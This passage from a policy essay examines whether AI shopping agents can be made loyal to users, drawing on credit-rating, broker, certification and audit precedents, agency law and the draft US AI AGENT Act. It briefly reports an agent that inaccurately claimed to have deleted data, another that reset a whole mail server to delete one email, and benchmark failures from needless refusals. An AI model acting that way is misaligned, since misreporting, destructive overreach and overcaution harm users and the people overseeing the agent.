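This condition applies to companies, since AI agents themselves have nothing to lose, as Cheong and colleagues point out. Some organisations would stay loyal even if cheating were profitable. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge contrasts a sanction model, in which people monitor a representative and punish it when it fails them, with a selection model, in which they choose one that already wants what they want. For that reason, a consumer association may be a better choice than a shopping company. But an organisation's motives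 are hard to verify from outside, and they may change when it runs short of money.

### Who pays the representative

An agent provider, data trust or consent manager needs income, and each source gives it a reason to please whoever is paying.

| Who pays | Whom the representative has reason to please | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The user | The user, unless it earns only when a deal goes through | People who cannot or will not pay go without |
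| The seller | The sellers that bring in the most revenue | The user pays indirectly, through the price |
| The platform | The platform and its own products | The user may have nowhere else to go |
| The state | The government that sets its budget | Taxes, and public inspectors to supervise it |
| Members | The largest or most active members | Someone has to recruit and organise them |

Credit ratings are the best-studied case of payment by the seller. A rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay, and investors rely on it because few of them can examine every bond. Investors used to pay for ratings. In 1970 Moody's began charging the borrowers who issue the bonds instead, and S&P did the same in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched. While only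 Moody's charged borrowers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P switched, its ratings rose to the same level. The increase averaged about a fifth of a rating category and appeared only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better grade. The higher rating saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in interest.

This is good evidence that the payer gained influence, but not that ratings became less useful to investors. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) covers the same change and concludes that agencies paid by issuers became relatively better at predicting defaults. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared three agencies paid by issuers with Egan-Jones, which investors pay. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate.

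Investors have their own interests, too. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment in which participants rated a company higher when an important client would gain if its value rose, and lower when the client had bet against it. The bias was weaker when the company had sophisticated investors who might scrutinise the rating. A data trust that depended on a few large members could favour them in the same way.

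Payment by sellers may do the most harm when products are complex. Fortune's *Report accuses Moody's of ratings bias* (2011) covers a study of Moody's ratings from 1980 to 2010. Of the investments rated A, 1.83% of corporate bonds defaulted, against 27.2% of structured products, which bundle many loans together. Both kinds of issuer paid for their ratings, so payment alone cannot explain the difference, and the financial crisis probably accounts for much of it. But few investors could check a structured product for themselves, just as few customers can check an insurance policy.

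### Banning the payment

Stockbrokers are a closer parallel to shopping agents. Many US brokers charge no commission and instead earn money from trading firms called wholesalers, which pay to fill their customers' orders. The Robinhood case suggests that customers bear the cost of this practice, known as payment for order flow, but the research is less clear. Schwarz, Barber and colleagues (2025), in *The “Actual Retail Price” of Equity Trades*, placed 85,000 simultaneous orders through six accounts at five brokers. The average cost of buying and then selling ranged across accounts from 0.07% to 0.46%, or from 70 cents to $4.60 on $1,000 of shares. Differences in what wholesalers paid the brokers did not explain that range. Levy, in *Payment for Order Flow and Price Improvement*, also ran a randomised experiment and found such payments neither clearly good nor clearly bad. Defenders of the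 practice argue that trading firms compete for the orders and often beat public exchange prices (for example, City AM, *Banning payment for order flow is an EU blunder*).

Brokers may simply be careless. In *Who Is Minding the Store?*, Huang, Jorion and colleagues (2024) studied 150,000 trades and found that some wholesalers were consistently more expensive than others for the same broker, yet most brokers hardly changed where they sent orders. In their simulation, routing orders by past performance would have cut trading costs by 34%. Banning payments from wholesalers to brokers would remove one reason for poor routing, but brokers could still neglect to compare wholesalers. An agent provider that took no money from insurers could fail its users in the same way if it never checked which of its sources give good quotes.

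The European Union has banned these payments anyway, with effect from March 2024, but Germany used an exemption until 30 June 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BaFin outlines key dos and don'ts for neobrokers* (2026). Three weeks after the exemption ended, BaFin, the German financial regulator, published examples of arrangements it would treat as evasion. In one, described in PayTechLaw's *The PFOF ban comes into force*, the companies that issue the investments pay an unusually high settlement fee to a trading venue in the broker's own corporate group, and the broker receives the profit as a dividend. Some brokers are also seeking ongoing commissions from providers of exchange-traded funds, which have not paid them before, according to osna.fm's *Neobrokers Target ETF Carrying Commissions, Challenging the Fees‑Free Era*.

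Companies would probably make similar attempts to evade a ban on sales commissions for AI agents. Instead of paying a commission, an insurer could buy advertising or "data services" from the parent company of the agent's provider. A rule that covers every benefit from the other side, including benefits to affiliates, is harder to evade, but it also prohibits some harmless deals and needs a regulator with enough staff to read the contracts.

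Ending payment for order flow did not have to make trading expensive for customers. Trade Republic, a large German broker, now says its software compares live quotes across exchanges and takes the best price, according to Finance Magnates' *Trade Republic Rebuilds Trade Execution as EU Payment-for-Order-Flow Ban Takes Hold*. Customers pay a €1 settlement fee.

Britain's Retail Distribution Review, which took effect at the end of 2012, stopped investment companies from paying commission to financial advisers on new advice, so clients had to pay advisers openly. A later review by the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that commission no longer drove advisers' recommendations, according to Financial Reporter's *FCA*. The FCA's *Post-implementation review of the Retail Distribution Review* (2014) found that product prices had fallen by at least as much as the old commissions.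 But advisers' charges had probably risen for some clients, so the review could not establish whether people paid less in total.

The British ban did not cover existing arrangements. According to Panayi's *FCA expected to align trail commission with Consumer Duty*, some advisers still receive "trail" commission, a yearly payment on investments they sold before the ban, more than thirteen years later, and the FCA is consulting on what to do about these payments. Lawmakers will face the same pressure to exempt existing contracts if they wait until agent providers depend on sales fees.

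Payment by the client did not remove every conflict either. Some pension advisers charged only if the client gave up a guaranteed workplace pension for one that depends on investments. The FCA's *Our ban on contingent charging and other remedies in 2020* reports that this encouraged unsuitable transfers. An agent that charged the woman only when it completed a purchase would likewise have a reason to buy something even if she would do better to keep her present policy, but a flat subscription avoids this.

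A subscription also leaves b unchanged. The provider would lose more if she left, but the insurer can still offer $20, and the subscription itself doesn't stop the provider from taking both payments.

### Paying for a seal of approval

A user who cannot inspect an agent might rely on someone who certifies it. Websites tried certification in the late 1990s. The best-known certifier, TRUSTe, charged sites up to $7,999 a year for a privacy seal. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, explained that a seal is a reason to trust a site only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. If untrustworthy sites are more likely to have it, a visitor who sees the seal should trust the site less.

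Edelman tested this with automated checks by SiteAdvisor, a company he advised. SiteAdvisor gave each site a fresh email address to see how much junk mail arrived, and installed each site's downloads to look for spyware. Of the sites TRUSTe had certified, 5.4% failed, compared with 2.5% of the others. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had not concluded that any of them required a site to change anything.

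TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that all successful applicants had to make changes first. The tests also measured junk mail and spyware, which TRUSTe's rules did not prohibit, so a site could fail them and still comply. But the FTC (2015), the US consumer-protection agency, later alleged that TRUSTe skipped more than 1,000 of its promised annual reviews between 2006 and 2013. The Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014) reported that TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle. That is less than $200 for each review it allegedly skipped.

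BBBOnLine, which offered a rival seal, also charged the sites it certified, up to $7,000 a year, but did better, so the sites' money is not the whole explanation. Only 3 of its 287 sites in Edelman's sample failed. Its local offices examined applicants in detail, while TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves. But the sample was small, and the advantage was not statistically significant. The careful reviews were also slow, and BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy seals when it stopped taking applications.

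Anyone who certifies AI agents, including under the US AI AGENT Act, will have to choose between cheap checks of every agent and thorough checks of a few. Agents also change with every new model or set of instructions, so a certificate issued last year may no longer describe the agent in use.

### Taking the choice away from the other side

Duflo and colleagues tested a different solution in the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting factories had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their emissions. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, according to the team's research summary, but the true figure was 59%. An audit often cost less than taking the measurements would have, which suggests that some auditors did not take them.

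The researchers enrolled 473 plants and randomly chose half for a new system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

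Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that incentives matter more here than finding honest people, which is a reason not to rely on Mansbridge's selection model alone. The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show whether random assignment, pay or repeat checks had the largest effect.

A similar arrangement for agents would assign an inspector to each provider, pay the inspector from a levy on the whole industry, and have someone repeat a sample of the inspections. The pool's administrator would have to resist pressure from whoever funds it. Loyalty is also harder to measure than emissions, since two engineers with the same instrument should get about the same number, while two insurance experts may disagree about which policy was better. Inspectors could avoid some disagreement by testing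 agents on purchases with a known best answer, such as two identical policies at different prices.

### Few firms and one supplier

Competition should help the user, because she can't credibly threaten to leave her representative if she has no alternative. Huang and colleagues found that existing wholesalers cut trading costs by 14% after a new one entered. But competition can have the opposite effect when the other side chooses the representative. Auditors in Gujarat competed hard on price, and the factories they audited could shop around for a cheap and convenient report.

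Concentration is also hard to reverse. At the end of 2023, the three largest rating agencies still accounted for 94% of outstanding ratings from agencies registered in the United States, according to the SEC (2025), compared with 98.8% in 2007. Excluding government securities, their share was about 79%. A regulator may hesitate to suspend a firm that everyone depends on, which weakens its threat to do so. But splitting the industry into small firms could leave each representative with too few customers to spot a 1% overcharge.

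The people inside an institution have their own interests. In examinations covering 2023, SEC staff found that an analyst at a large credit rating agency had voted on the rating of an issuer whose securities the analyst owned. The agency later dismissed the analyst. At a small agency, a senior employee involved in sales discussed with an analyst the need to act on numerous ratings, and the agency then hastily convened a rating committee. These are individual cases, but the industry has detailed rules on conflicts and yearly inspections.

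Regulators' staff can have conflicts of interest too. An official who hopes to join an agent provider in two years may be reluctant to fine it, and one who has just left a provider may share its assumptions. A waiting period before officials can work for companies they supervised would reduce the temptation to be lenient. It would also deter some of the people who understand the software best, since many of them expect to spend most of their careers in the industry.

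Unlike a human broker, an AI representative depends on the companies that build and run it. Cheong and colleagues note that the company that trains a model, the company that hosts it and the developer that builds an agent on it all shape what the agent does, in ways the user can neither see nor change. A consumer association might watch over people's purchases with an agent that runs on a model from the very company whose shopping agent it is supposed to watch. That company could raise its prices, withdraw the model or change how the model behaves in an update that nobody at the association can examine.

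The association could use a second supplier, but it would have to test everything twice and keep both systems working. It could also run a model on its own computers, which would protect it from sudden changes by the supplier but not from biases the model already has from training. A weaker model may also miss more.

### Will people pay for loyalty?

The obvious objection to most of these remedies is that people like free services. Muse is free, and a loyal competitor that takes no money from sellers would have to charge its users.

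Britain's experience offers some support for each side. Professional Adviser's *Advisers charging post RDR despite lower product prices* reports that few clients seem to have left because advisers began to charge openly. Clients cared more about trust and reputation than about cost. But these people already used an adviser. Professional Paraplanner's *FCA review states RDR/FAMR failing to hit advice targets* reports that a later FCA review found 67% of people did not think they needed advice. Someone who already has a free agent on her phone may see even less reason to pay for another.

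In the insurance example, though, the woman could easily afford to pay for her provider's loyalty. The insurer pays the provider $20 for a sale that costs her $290, so she would come out well ahead even if she paid the provider $100 to refuse the commission. She doesn't do so because she doesn't know how large the commission is or how much the sale costs her. An independent body that published how much each agent's users overpay would give her a reason to switch, and it would cost far less than running a rival agent.

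Even then, some people could not afford the loyal agent. A legal duty that also covered free services would protect them, but those services would have to find other income, start charging or close. Most people could afford a small fee like Trade Republic's, but it could still be a poor bargain for someone who uses an agent mainly to buy groceries, where there is less money to lose.

Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, has discussed a "Loyal Agent" trustmark with the GliaNet Alliance and others. According to Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents*, the participants considered whether Consumer Reports or a new professional association should lead certification, and they disagreed on whether loyalty should have three levels or a single standard. They assumed that trust brings companies financial and brand advantages, which is plausible if customers can tell which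 companies deserve it. But if providers paid for the mark, the certifier would depend on them for its income, as TRUSTe did on the websites it certified.

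## Can the law make the company behind an agent loyal to its user?

Courts have long had rules for human agents who receive offers like the insurer's $20. A lawyer or broker who acts for a client is a fiduciary, and one who keeps a secret commission breaches the duty of loyalty even if the client lost nothing. A company that runs a shopping agent does much the same job, but it is far from clear that it has the same duty.

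### What a human agent owes

In the United States these duties come mostly from court decisions. The standard summary is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which the American Law Institute published in 2006. Cheong and colleagues focus on four of the duties it describes, each of which has an obvious counterpart in the insurance renewal.

| Duty | What a human agent must do | A breach in the insurance renewal |
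|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Act only for the client and take no secret profit | Taking $20 to pick a dearer insurer |
| Disclosure | Tell the client what she would want to know | Not mentioning the $1,500 policy |
| Care | Show the competence and diligence normal for the job | Never checking for burst-pipe cover |
| Obedience | Stay within the authority given and follow lawful instructions | Spending $1,850 |

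An agent's duty to obey its client leaves it room for judgement. Riedl and Desai imagine a client who wants a document delivered by 10 a.m. and allows up to $100 for delivery. The agent may pay UPS $95 rather than the postal service $75 if it reasonably thinks UPS is more reliable. If it pays $150, it owes the client the extra $50.

The duty of loyalty stops the agent from profiting from that freedom. An agent given $10,000 to buy 100 widgets, who finds them for $9,000, can't keep the difference. The main attraction of the duty for someone who uses an AI agent is that it applies even if the instructions don't mention it. The woman's price cap only rules out policies above $1,800, while loyalty would also cover a choice between a $1,790 policy and a better one at $1,500.

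### Who would owe the duty?

The software itself can't owe the user a duty of loyalty, because it has no money to pay damages and lacks abilities that such duties assume. Cheong and colleagues describe an agent that told a researcher it had deleted certain names. It had removed them from a memory file, but they were still in the running conversation. Another agent reset an entire mail server to delete one email.

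Newer models may make fewer mistakes like these, but courts would still lack a clear standard for applying the duty of care to them. A court compares a careless broker with a competent one, and it knows what competence means from licensing exams, professional codes and decades of malpractice cases. AI agents have benchmarks, but these rank models without setting a minimum acceptable level of performance.

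The duty therefore has to fall on a company, and legal scholars disagree about whether it already does. Riedl and Desai think courts may draw on agency law when an AI agent harms its user, and they advise companies to prepare by building loyalty into their agents. They cite eBay, which spent almost $20 million a year detecting counterfeits although no law required it, and then won a lawsuit brought by the jeweller Tiffany.

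Genasci Smith and colleagues think judges are unlikely to impose a duty of loyalty on their own, because an agency relationship requires the client to control what the agent does. Cheong and colleagues also see control as the main obstacle, since several companies share it and the user has very little. Riedl and Desai discuss OpenAI's published rules for its models from February 2025, which ranked the platform's instructions above the user's.

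Cheong and colleagues also reject the possible shortcut of applying the rule that employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit at work. Under that rule, courts ask whether the employee was doing the job or pursuing a personal purpose, which software does not have.

The argument from control may wrongly exclude lawyers, who are their clients' agents even though few clients could tell them how to draft a contract and clients can't see what they are thinking. A more serious difficulty is that agency also requires the agent's consent, which AI companies have not given. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) compared the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026. None accepted a duty of loyalty, and paying for a better plan generally didn't change that. OpenAI's business terms state that the company and its customers are independent contractors. Its consumer terms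 omit that sentence but place most of the risk on the user through warnings and limits on liability.

These were general assistants, not purchasing agents like Muse and Dots, which came out months later. A court might view a product differently if it promises to shop for its user. But clauses denying any fiduciary relationship are routine. Greenwood notes that even Consumer Reports, which has worked on a trustmark for loyal agents, has one in its user agreement.

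Companies that sell software to law firms, by contrast, often accept a limited agency role, along with strict rules on confidentiality and the use of data. They do this to win lawyers as customers, because under *United States v. Kovel* (1961) the confidentiality of talks between lawyer and client can extend to an outsider who works as the lawyer's agent. So technology companies can accept such duties when the customer needs them and has the bargaining power to insist, but someone renewing her home insurance lacks that power.

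This dispute is largely about English-speaking legal systems. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that proposals based on agency law mostly ignore civil-law countries, which include most of Europe.

### Loyalty to users and to shareholders

The idea of making technology companies fiduciaries is older than AI agents. In 2015 the law professor Jack Balkin proposed treating companies that collect large amounts of personal data as "information fiduciaries", an idea he later developed with Jonathan Zittrain, another law professor. They wanted platforms to have obligations like those of doctors and lawyers, and they used Google's behavioural advertising as an example of disloyalty (Goodman 2026, *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*). *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson 2026) applies a similar argument to chatbots, because people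 tell them about their health and money.

The best-known critics are Lina Khan, who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and David Pozen. In 2019 they argued that the directors of a company like Facebook already owe a duty to its shareholders. If the company earns money by tracking users and selling their attention, it can't put users first without harming the shareholders. They also feared that lawmakers would settle for a vague duty and neglect stronger measures, such as limits on the company's business model or size.

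Genasci Smith and colleagues answer that medical and financial companies have long faced this conflict. They have shareholders, but their duties to patients and clients sometimes take priority. A statute can separate the two roles. The US Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, for example, makes a company a pension fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions. An employer may consider its own profits when it decides how generous a pension to offer, but not when it invests the pension fund's money. By the same logic, Meta could pursue profit when it sets the price of Muse, but not when Muse picks an insurer.

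This is a good answer to the legal objection. Directors' duties to shareholders have never required a company to break the law, so a statute that imposed loyalty to users would settle which duty comes first. It is a weaker answer to the commercial objection. A provider that depends on sales fees would lose money every time it was loyal, so it would always have a reason to test the limits of the duty. In the earlier condition for loyalty, the duty raises the penalty but doesn't change the insurer's offer.

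Another old objection is weaker for AI agents. A social network serves millions of people with conflicting interests and rarely acts for any one of them, so agency law fit it poorly. Cheong and colleagues accept that agency law fits AI agents better, since each user hands over a particular task. But users' interests can still conflict. If two Muse users bargain with each other over a bicycle, Meta acts for both buyer and seller, and a human agent in that position would need the informed consent of both.

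Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to create a duty of loyalty by statute, starting with fields such as healthcare and finance. The duty would cover both the company that trains the model and the one that offers the agent, but only for tasks the user has delegated. The companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could affect the agent's choices, and they could not steer users in ways that materially undermined their interests. They would need informed consent to use the user's data for anything beyond the task, and the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions.

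The ban on steering would do most of the work, because disclosure and consent are less useful to someone who isn't watching.

### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* on 29 June 2026. He introduced it on 21 July as S. 5051, together with bills on data centres, worker retraining and the security of AI models, according to his office's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026). The U.S. Senate's record lists him as the only sponsor and shows that the bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so Warner will almost certainly have to reintroduce it.

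The introduced bill appears to keep the June draft's main features. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the bill includes a right to delegate, access to platforms, duties that users cannot waive and registration with the FTC, all of which are in the draft. Both versions are 25 pages long.

The draft would give anyone who uses a large online platform the right to appoint a "custodial user agent" to shop, post and change settings there on the same terms as the user. A platform counts as large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year.

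Few if any home insurers would meet that threshold, so the woman would gain no right to send her agent to them. The agent might still owe her duties under the Act. If she had also authorised it to shop on Amazon, it would be a custodial user agent, whose duties cover her purchases and financial accounts in general. An agent that dealt only with small insurers would probably fall outside the Act altogether.

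**Access to platforms.** A large platform would have to maintain an interface for outside agents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. If it gave its own shopping agent access, it would have to give competitors functionally equivalent access. It could charge for heavy use in proportion to its costs and risks, and refuse agents that failed its published security standards. A refused provider would have 14 days to fix the problem and could appeal to the FTC, but the platform could keep the agent out in the meantime.

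Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity is about this kind of access. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an agent that can shop on Amazon through the user's own account. Amazon sued in November 2025, alleging that Comet entered customers' accounts without Amazon's permission and disguised itself as an ordinary browser. Perplexity replied that an agent working for a customer should have the customer's rights. In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, reasoning that a customer's permission is not the same as Amazon's. An appeals court soon put the order on hold.

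If the judge's reasoning prevails, a platform can shut out every agent except its own, and even a loyal agent would be no use there. The AI AGENT Act would give Perplexity a different way in from the one it chose. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill sends agents through a separate "door" and does not deal with an agent that controls the user's browser and acts as the user. The separate door makes it easier to identify and remove dangerous agents. It also lets the platform see which visitors are software, and the platform could then show them different offers unless the equal-terms rule stopped it.

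A provider would have to register with the FTC before its agents used these interfaces. The FTC could let providers vouch for themselves, and it or a certifier would then have 180 days to evaluate each one, so an unexamined agent could apparently operate for about six months. The draft counts a person who runs an agent only for herself as a provider, so a hobbyist with an open-source agent on a home computer would have to register before the agent could shop on Amazon through the new interface.

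**The duties.** A custodial user agent would have to:

- protect the user's data, and never use it for advertising, profiling, sale or any other secondary commercial purpose;
- avoid acting in ways that benefit the agent to the user's detriment, cause her foreseeable harm, or go against her directions or reasonable expectations;
- show the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person;
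- keep real-time records of its actions and give them to her on request;
- obtain her express, specific and revocable permission before passing its authority to another company's agent, which would then owe her the same duties.

No contract, terms of service or consent could waive these duties. That is stricter than agency law, which lets a client accept a conflict of interest once she understands it, and stricter than the Stanford proposal, which would let her agree to other uses of her data. Some people would happily trade their shopping history for a cheaper agent, and the bill would not let them. But most online consent is given by clicking on a page nobody reads, so duties that could be waived that way would protect very few people.

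The loyalty clause prohibits conduct that benefits "the custodial user agent", which the draft defines as software, but a commission benefits the company that runs the software. A court would probably read the clause to cover the company too, and the ban on foreseeable harm might also cover commissions, but a provider's lawyers would certainly argue that the clause applies only to the software. Adding "or its provider" after "the custodial user agent" would remove the ambiguity.

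The bill also does not ban commissions. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, a summary of the draft from Senator Mark Warner's office, mentions user fees, advertising that doesn't rely on tracking, and possibly affiliate links as sources of revenue, provided that the agent doesn't put its own interests ahead of the user's. Meta could probably keep its planned fee on sales through Muse. To challenge the fee, the FTC would have to show that it changed what Muse recommended, which is much harder than showing that Meta received it. Britain avoided this problem by banning commissions for financial advisers.

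The clause on records may not cover the most useful evidence. The woman's agent would have to record its own actions, such as asking twenty insurers for quotes and accepting one, but the clause does not expressly require it to keep the nineteen quotes it rejected. She would also see the records only if she asked for them.

The rule on passing authority to another agent covers a step for which the payment protocol AP2 has no mandate. If a user's agent handed a search to a comparison service's agent, the second agent would also owe the user loyalty. In practice, the user might have to approve every specialist agent before her own agent could use it, and people who get many permission requests tend to approve them all.

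### Who may certify an agent

The FTC could recognise independent bodies to certify agents. The provider of a certified agent would be presumed to have complied with its duties unless the FTC produced evidence to the contrary. A lenient certifier would therefore do more damage than TRUSTe did with its privacy seals, because it would make providers harder to prosecute as well as mislead users.

The draft tries to prevent this with a rule on independence. The FTC could not recognise a certifier that any single provider or large platform owned or controlled, or that got most of its revenue from any single one of them. This would exclude a certifier that was obviously one company's creature, but not much else:

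- Two providers could each supply half of a certifier's revenue, since half is not a majority.
- Ten providers could jointly set up a certifier and supply all of its income.
- A provider that supplied 45% could threaten to leave, and few organisations can ignore the loss of 45% of their income.
- Insurers and other sellers could fund the certifier without limit, because the rule covers only providers and large platforms.

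TRUSTe and the big credit-rating agencies would probably have passed, because each had many paying customers. Firms don't need a majority to influence a certifier if they all want an easy test.

A stricter rule could count all the money a certifier receives from companies with an interest in the result. But a certifier that took no money from the industry would need public funds or donations. It may be more realistic to adopt Gujarat's system of pooled fees, assigned auditors and repeat checks, with the FTC assigning the certifiers. The draft requires certifiers to make periodic assessments, but it doesn't prevent a provider from choosing the most lenient certifier.

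### What happens to a disloyal provider

The FTC could remove a provider from the register or seek fines, and it would have to count each affected user as a separate violation. This is probably the strongest part of the bill. The maximum penalty for breaking an FTC rule was $53,088 per violation in 2025. If the FTC imposed the maximum, the expected fine would exceed a $20 commission even with only about a 0.04% chance of being caught. The total would grow with the number of affected users.

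Courts seldom impose the maximum, however, and a full penalty for ten million users would be about $530 billion, which no company could pay. The draft also attributes an agent's violations to its provider when they form a "pattern or practice", so the provider may not be held responsible for a single bad purchase.

Users could complain to the FTC, but the draft gives them no right to sue. Genasci Smith and colleagues think private lawsuits would not be enough anyway, because steering is invisible and each person loses little. They would also require providers to report harmful incidents to the FTC. The draft directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to identify or write standards for verifying agents and their authority. Genasci Smith and colleagues consider it a gap that registered providers would not have to use these standards.

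The draft bill also does not determine who bears the loss when an agent makes an honest mistake. If a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and the agent books one that is far more expensive than she expected, the loss could fall on her, the hotel, the platform or the provider, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. The bill would create a working group of federal agencies to study losses from fraud, misuse and mistakes by agents, but the group's task is to prevent harm to businesses and the government, not to users.

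All of this depends on the FTC. Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, warns that the agency is less independent than the bill assumes. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's authority to fire the heads of independent agencies. She is especially worried about registration, and with good reason. The FTC would decide who may operate an agent on the largest platforms and would hear appeals from those the platforms refuse. A president who could dismiss its commissioners could press them to favor a friendly company or shut out a critic. Leaving some enforcement to the states would reduce this danger. The bill overrides state law only where they conflict, so states might be able to add their own duties and a right to sue.

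### Europe and Britain

European and British law relies less on loyalty and more on general bans on unfair practices. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already prohibits a company from hiding that a seller paid for a higher place in search results. It also requires professional diligence, the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect from a trader in that field. Neither rule depends on whether the company agreed to be anyone's agent, so the American argument about control and consent mostly doesn't arise.

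The EU's Digital Markets Act adds a ban on favouring one's own products, but it covers only the largest platforms, which the European Commission designates. These platforms must also open some of their services to competitors. Goodman cites the disputes with Apple and Meta as evidence that such rules are hard to enforce, so Warner's access clauses could be hard to enforce too.

In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority can decide for itself that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. In guidance published in March 2026, the authority told businesses that they are as responsible for their AI agents as for their employees.

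These rules also work less well when an agent decides for the consumer. Courts usually ask whether a practice would lead an average consumer to make a decision she would not otherwise have made. If an insurer pays the provider of her agent and the agent then buys that insurer's policy, she has made no decision at that point. A court could treat her original choice of agent as the relevant decision, or treat the agent's choice as hers. A duty of loyalty avoids the problem because it applies to the provider's conduct, regardless of what the consumer believed.

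### How to prove disloyalty

Suppose one of these laws applies and the woman's agent bought the $1,790 policy. The provider will answer that its agent expected her to value quick claims handling. Goodman thinks it may be very hard to tell an honest misreading of someone's preferences from self-dealing, because people want several things at once and rarely state them all. She also doubts that auditors can yet reliably establish why an agent acted as it did, especially when several agents were involved. She doesn't consider this a fatal flaw in the bill, because government can promote the development of auditing methods.

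Investigators could test whether a commission sways an agent by giving it the same request many times, half with the commission in place and half without. If the agent picked the paying insurer much more often with the commission in place, the commission would be the likely cause, whatever reason the agent gave. Outsiders can't switch off a provider's commissions, so the law would have to give the FTC or a certifier access to the provider's systems. The agent's hidden instructions would be even better evidence. Cheong and colleagues note that, without them, an observer can't tell whether a harmful result came from carelessness or a deliberate choice.

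Agency law makes proof easier in another way. A human agent who breaches the duty can be made to hand over the profit, so the client need not show what a better deal would have cost. In the woman's case, finding an undisclosed $20 payment in the provider's accounts would be enough. Warner's loyalty clause requires both a benefit to the provider and a detriment to the user, which reopens the dispute over what she really wanted.

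The burden of proof matters too. Cheong and colleagues suggest presumptions against the party better placed to know what happened, as in the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. A provider that could not produce its records would then lose. The AI AGENT Act's main presumption instead favours the certified provider, even though it holds nearly all the evidence.

Researchers have begun to turn legal duties into tests. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) converts five duties into events that software can detect in a negotiation log. For example, an agent fails on confidentiality if it reveals the user's price limit, and on obedience if it makes a commitment without permission. But it satisfies loyalty as long as it never accepts terms worse than the user's limit, so the $1,790 policy would count as a loyal purchase. The benchmark reports the quality of the deal as a separate figure, which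 is more relevant to the woman's $290.

Loyal Agents, a partnership between the Stanford Digital Economy Lab and Consumer Reports' innovation lab, has tried a broader test. Greenwood built the test around a contract that a provider could choose to sign. The contract lists duties such as loyalty, care and disclosure, and a second file contains the user's limits, such as $200 per purchase and a list of approved shops. The project's aims also include a handbook on fiduciary duties for agents and research into trustmarks.

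He put both into the instructions of GPT-4o-mini and gave it 47 invented requests, 40 from consumers and 7 from businesses. Seven automatic checks tested for specific behaviour, and a larger model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer matched what a loyal agent should do. GPT-4o passed 33 of the 40 consumer answers and all 7 business answers.

All seven failures came from too much caution. When asked what a 2018 Honda Civic was worth, the model replied that valuations were outside its authority. It also refused to recommend a restaurant because restaurants weren't on the list of approved shops. A strict legal duty could also push providers toward too much caution, since an agent that refuses a task rarely gets its provider sued.

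In every scenario, the model also passed the check for asking the user before buying. The check is based on the part of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act that can let people cancel a transaction if the system gave them no chance to correct an error. Asking is sensible when the user is there to answer, but if a woman has gone to work and wants the policy bought by the evening, it returns the decision to her when she couldn't make it.

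The test provides much less evidence about conflicts of interest. That check applied in only 3 of the 47 scenarios, and the model passed all 3. A model that gave in to a commission 60% of the time would still pass all three about once in sixteen tries. An earlier version of the software inflated the result by awarding a pass for "No compensation detected" in scenarios that contained no sign of a payment. Greenwood corrected this in April 2026 and now marks those cases as not applicable. The flight experiments by Maier and colleagues tested the conflict directly, and their results were much less reassuring about whether instructions to be loyal work.

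Greenwood acknowledges other limits. He wrote or selected the scenarios to exercise particular duties, so the pass rates don't predict how often agents fail in ordinary use. He had not measured how much the judging model's scores vary between runs, or tested long conversations or attempts to trick the agent. He also tested a model with a loyal contract in its instructions rather than a commercial product, and a provider that wanted the insurer's $20 would write different instructions.

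## Can data trusts bargain for their members?

A duty of loyalty is meant to make the company behind the agent behave well. A data trust would move some decisions from that company to trustees who have no stake in the sale. In the insurance renewal, the trustees would decide which insurers learn about the burst pipe and how they may use that information.

Delacroix and Lawrence set out the best-known version of the idea in *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019). They argue that a person acting alone has no real power to negotiate over her data, that a large group can gain some by pooling its members' rights, and that trust law can stop the pool's manager from acting against their interests. The claim about pooling is the weakest of the three, because European law gives people only some of the rights that a trust would need in order to bargain.

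### How a legal trust works

A trust separates control of an asset from its benefits. The settlor puts the asset into the trust, and the trustee holds and manages it for the beneficiary. Delacroix and Lawrence trace the arrangement to medieval England. Like the woman at work, a crusader had to rely on someone else while he was away, and he might transfer the title to his land to that person. If he couldn't get it back on his return, the ordinary courts offered him no remedy, so a separate court of equity developed to provide one.

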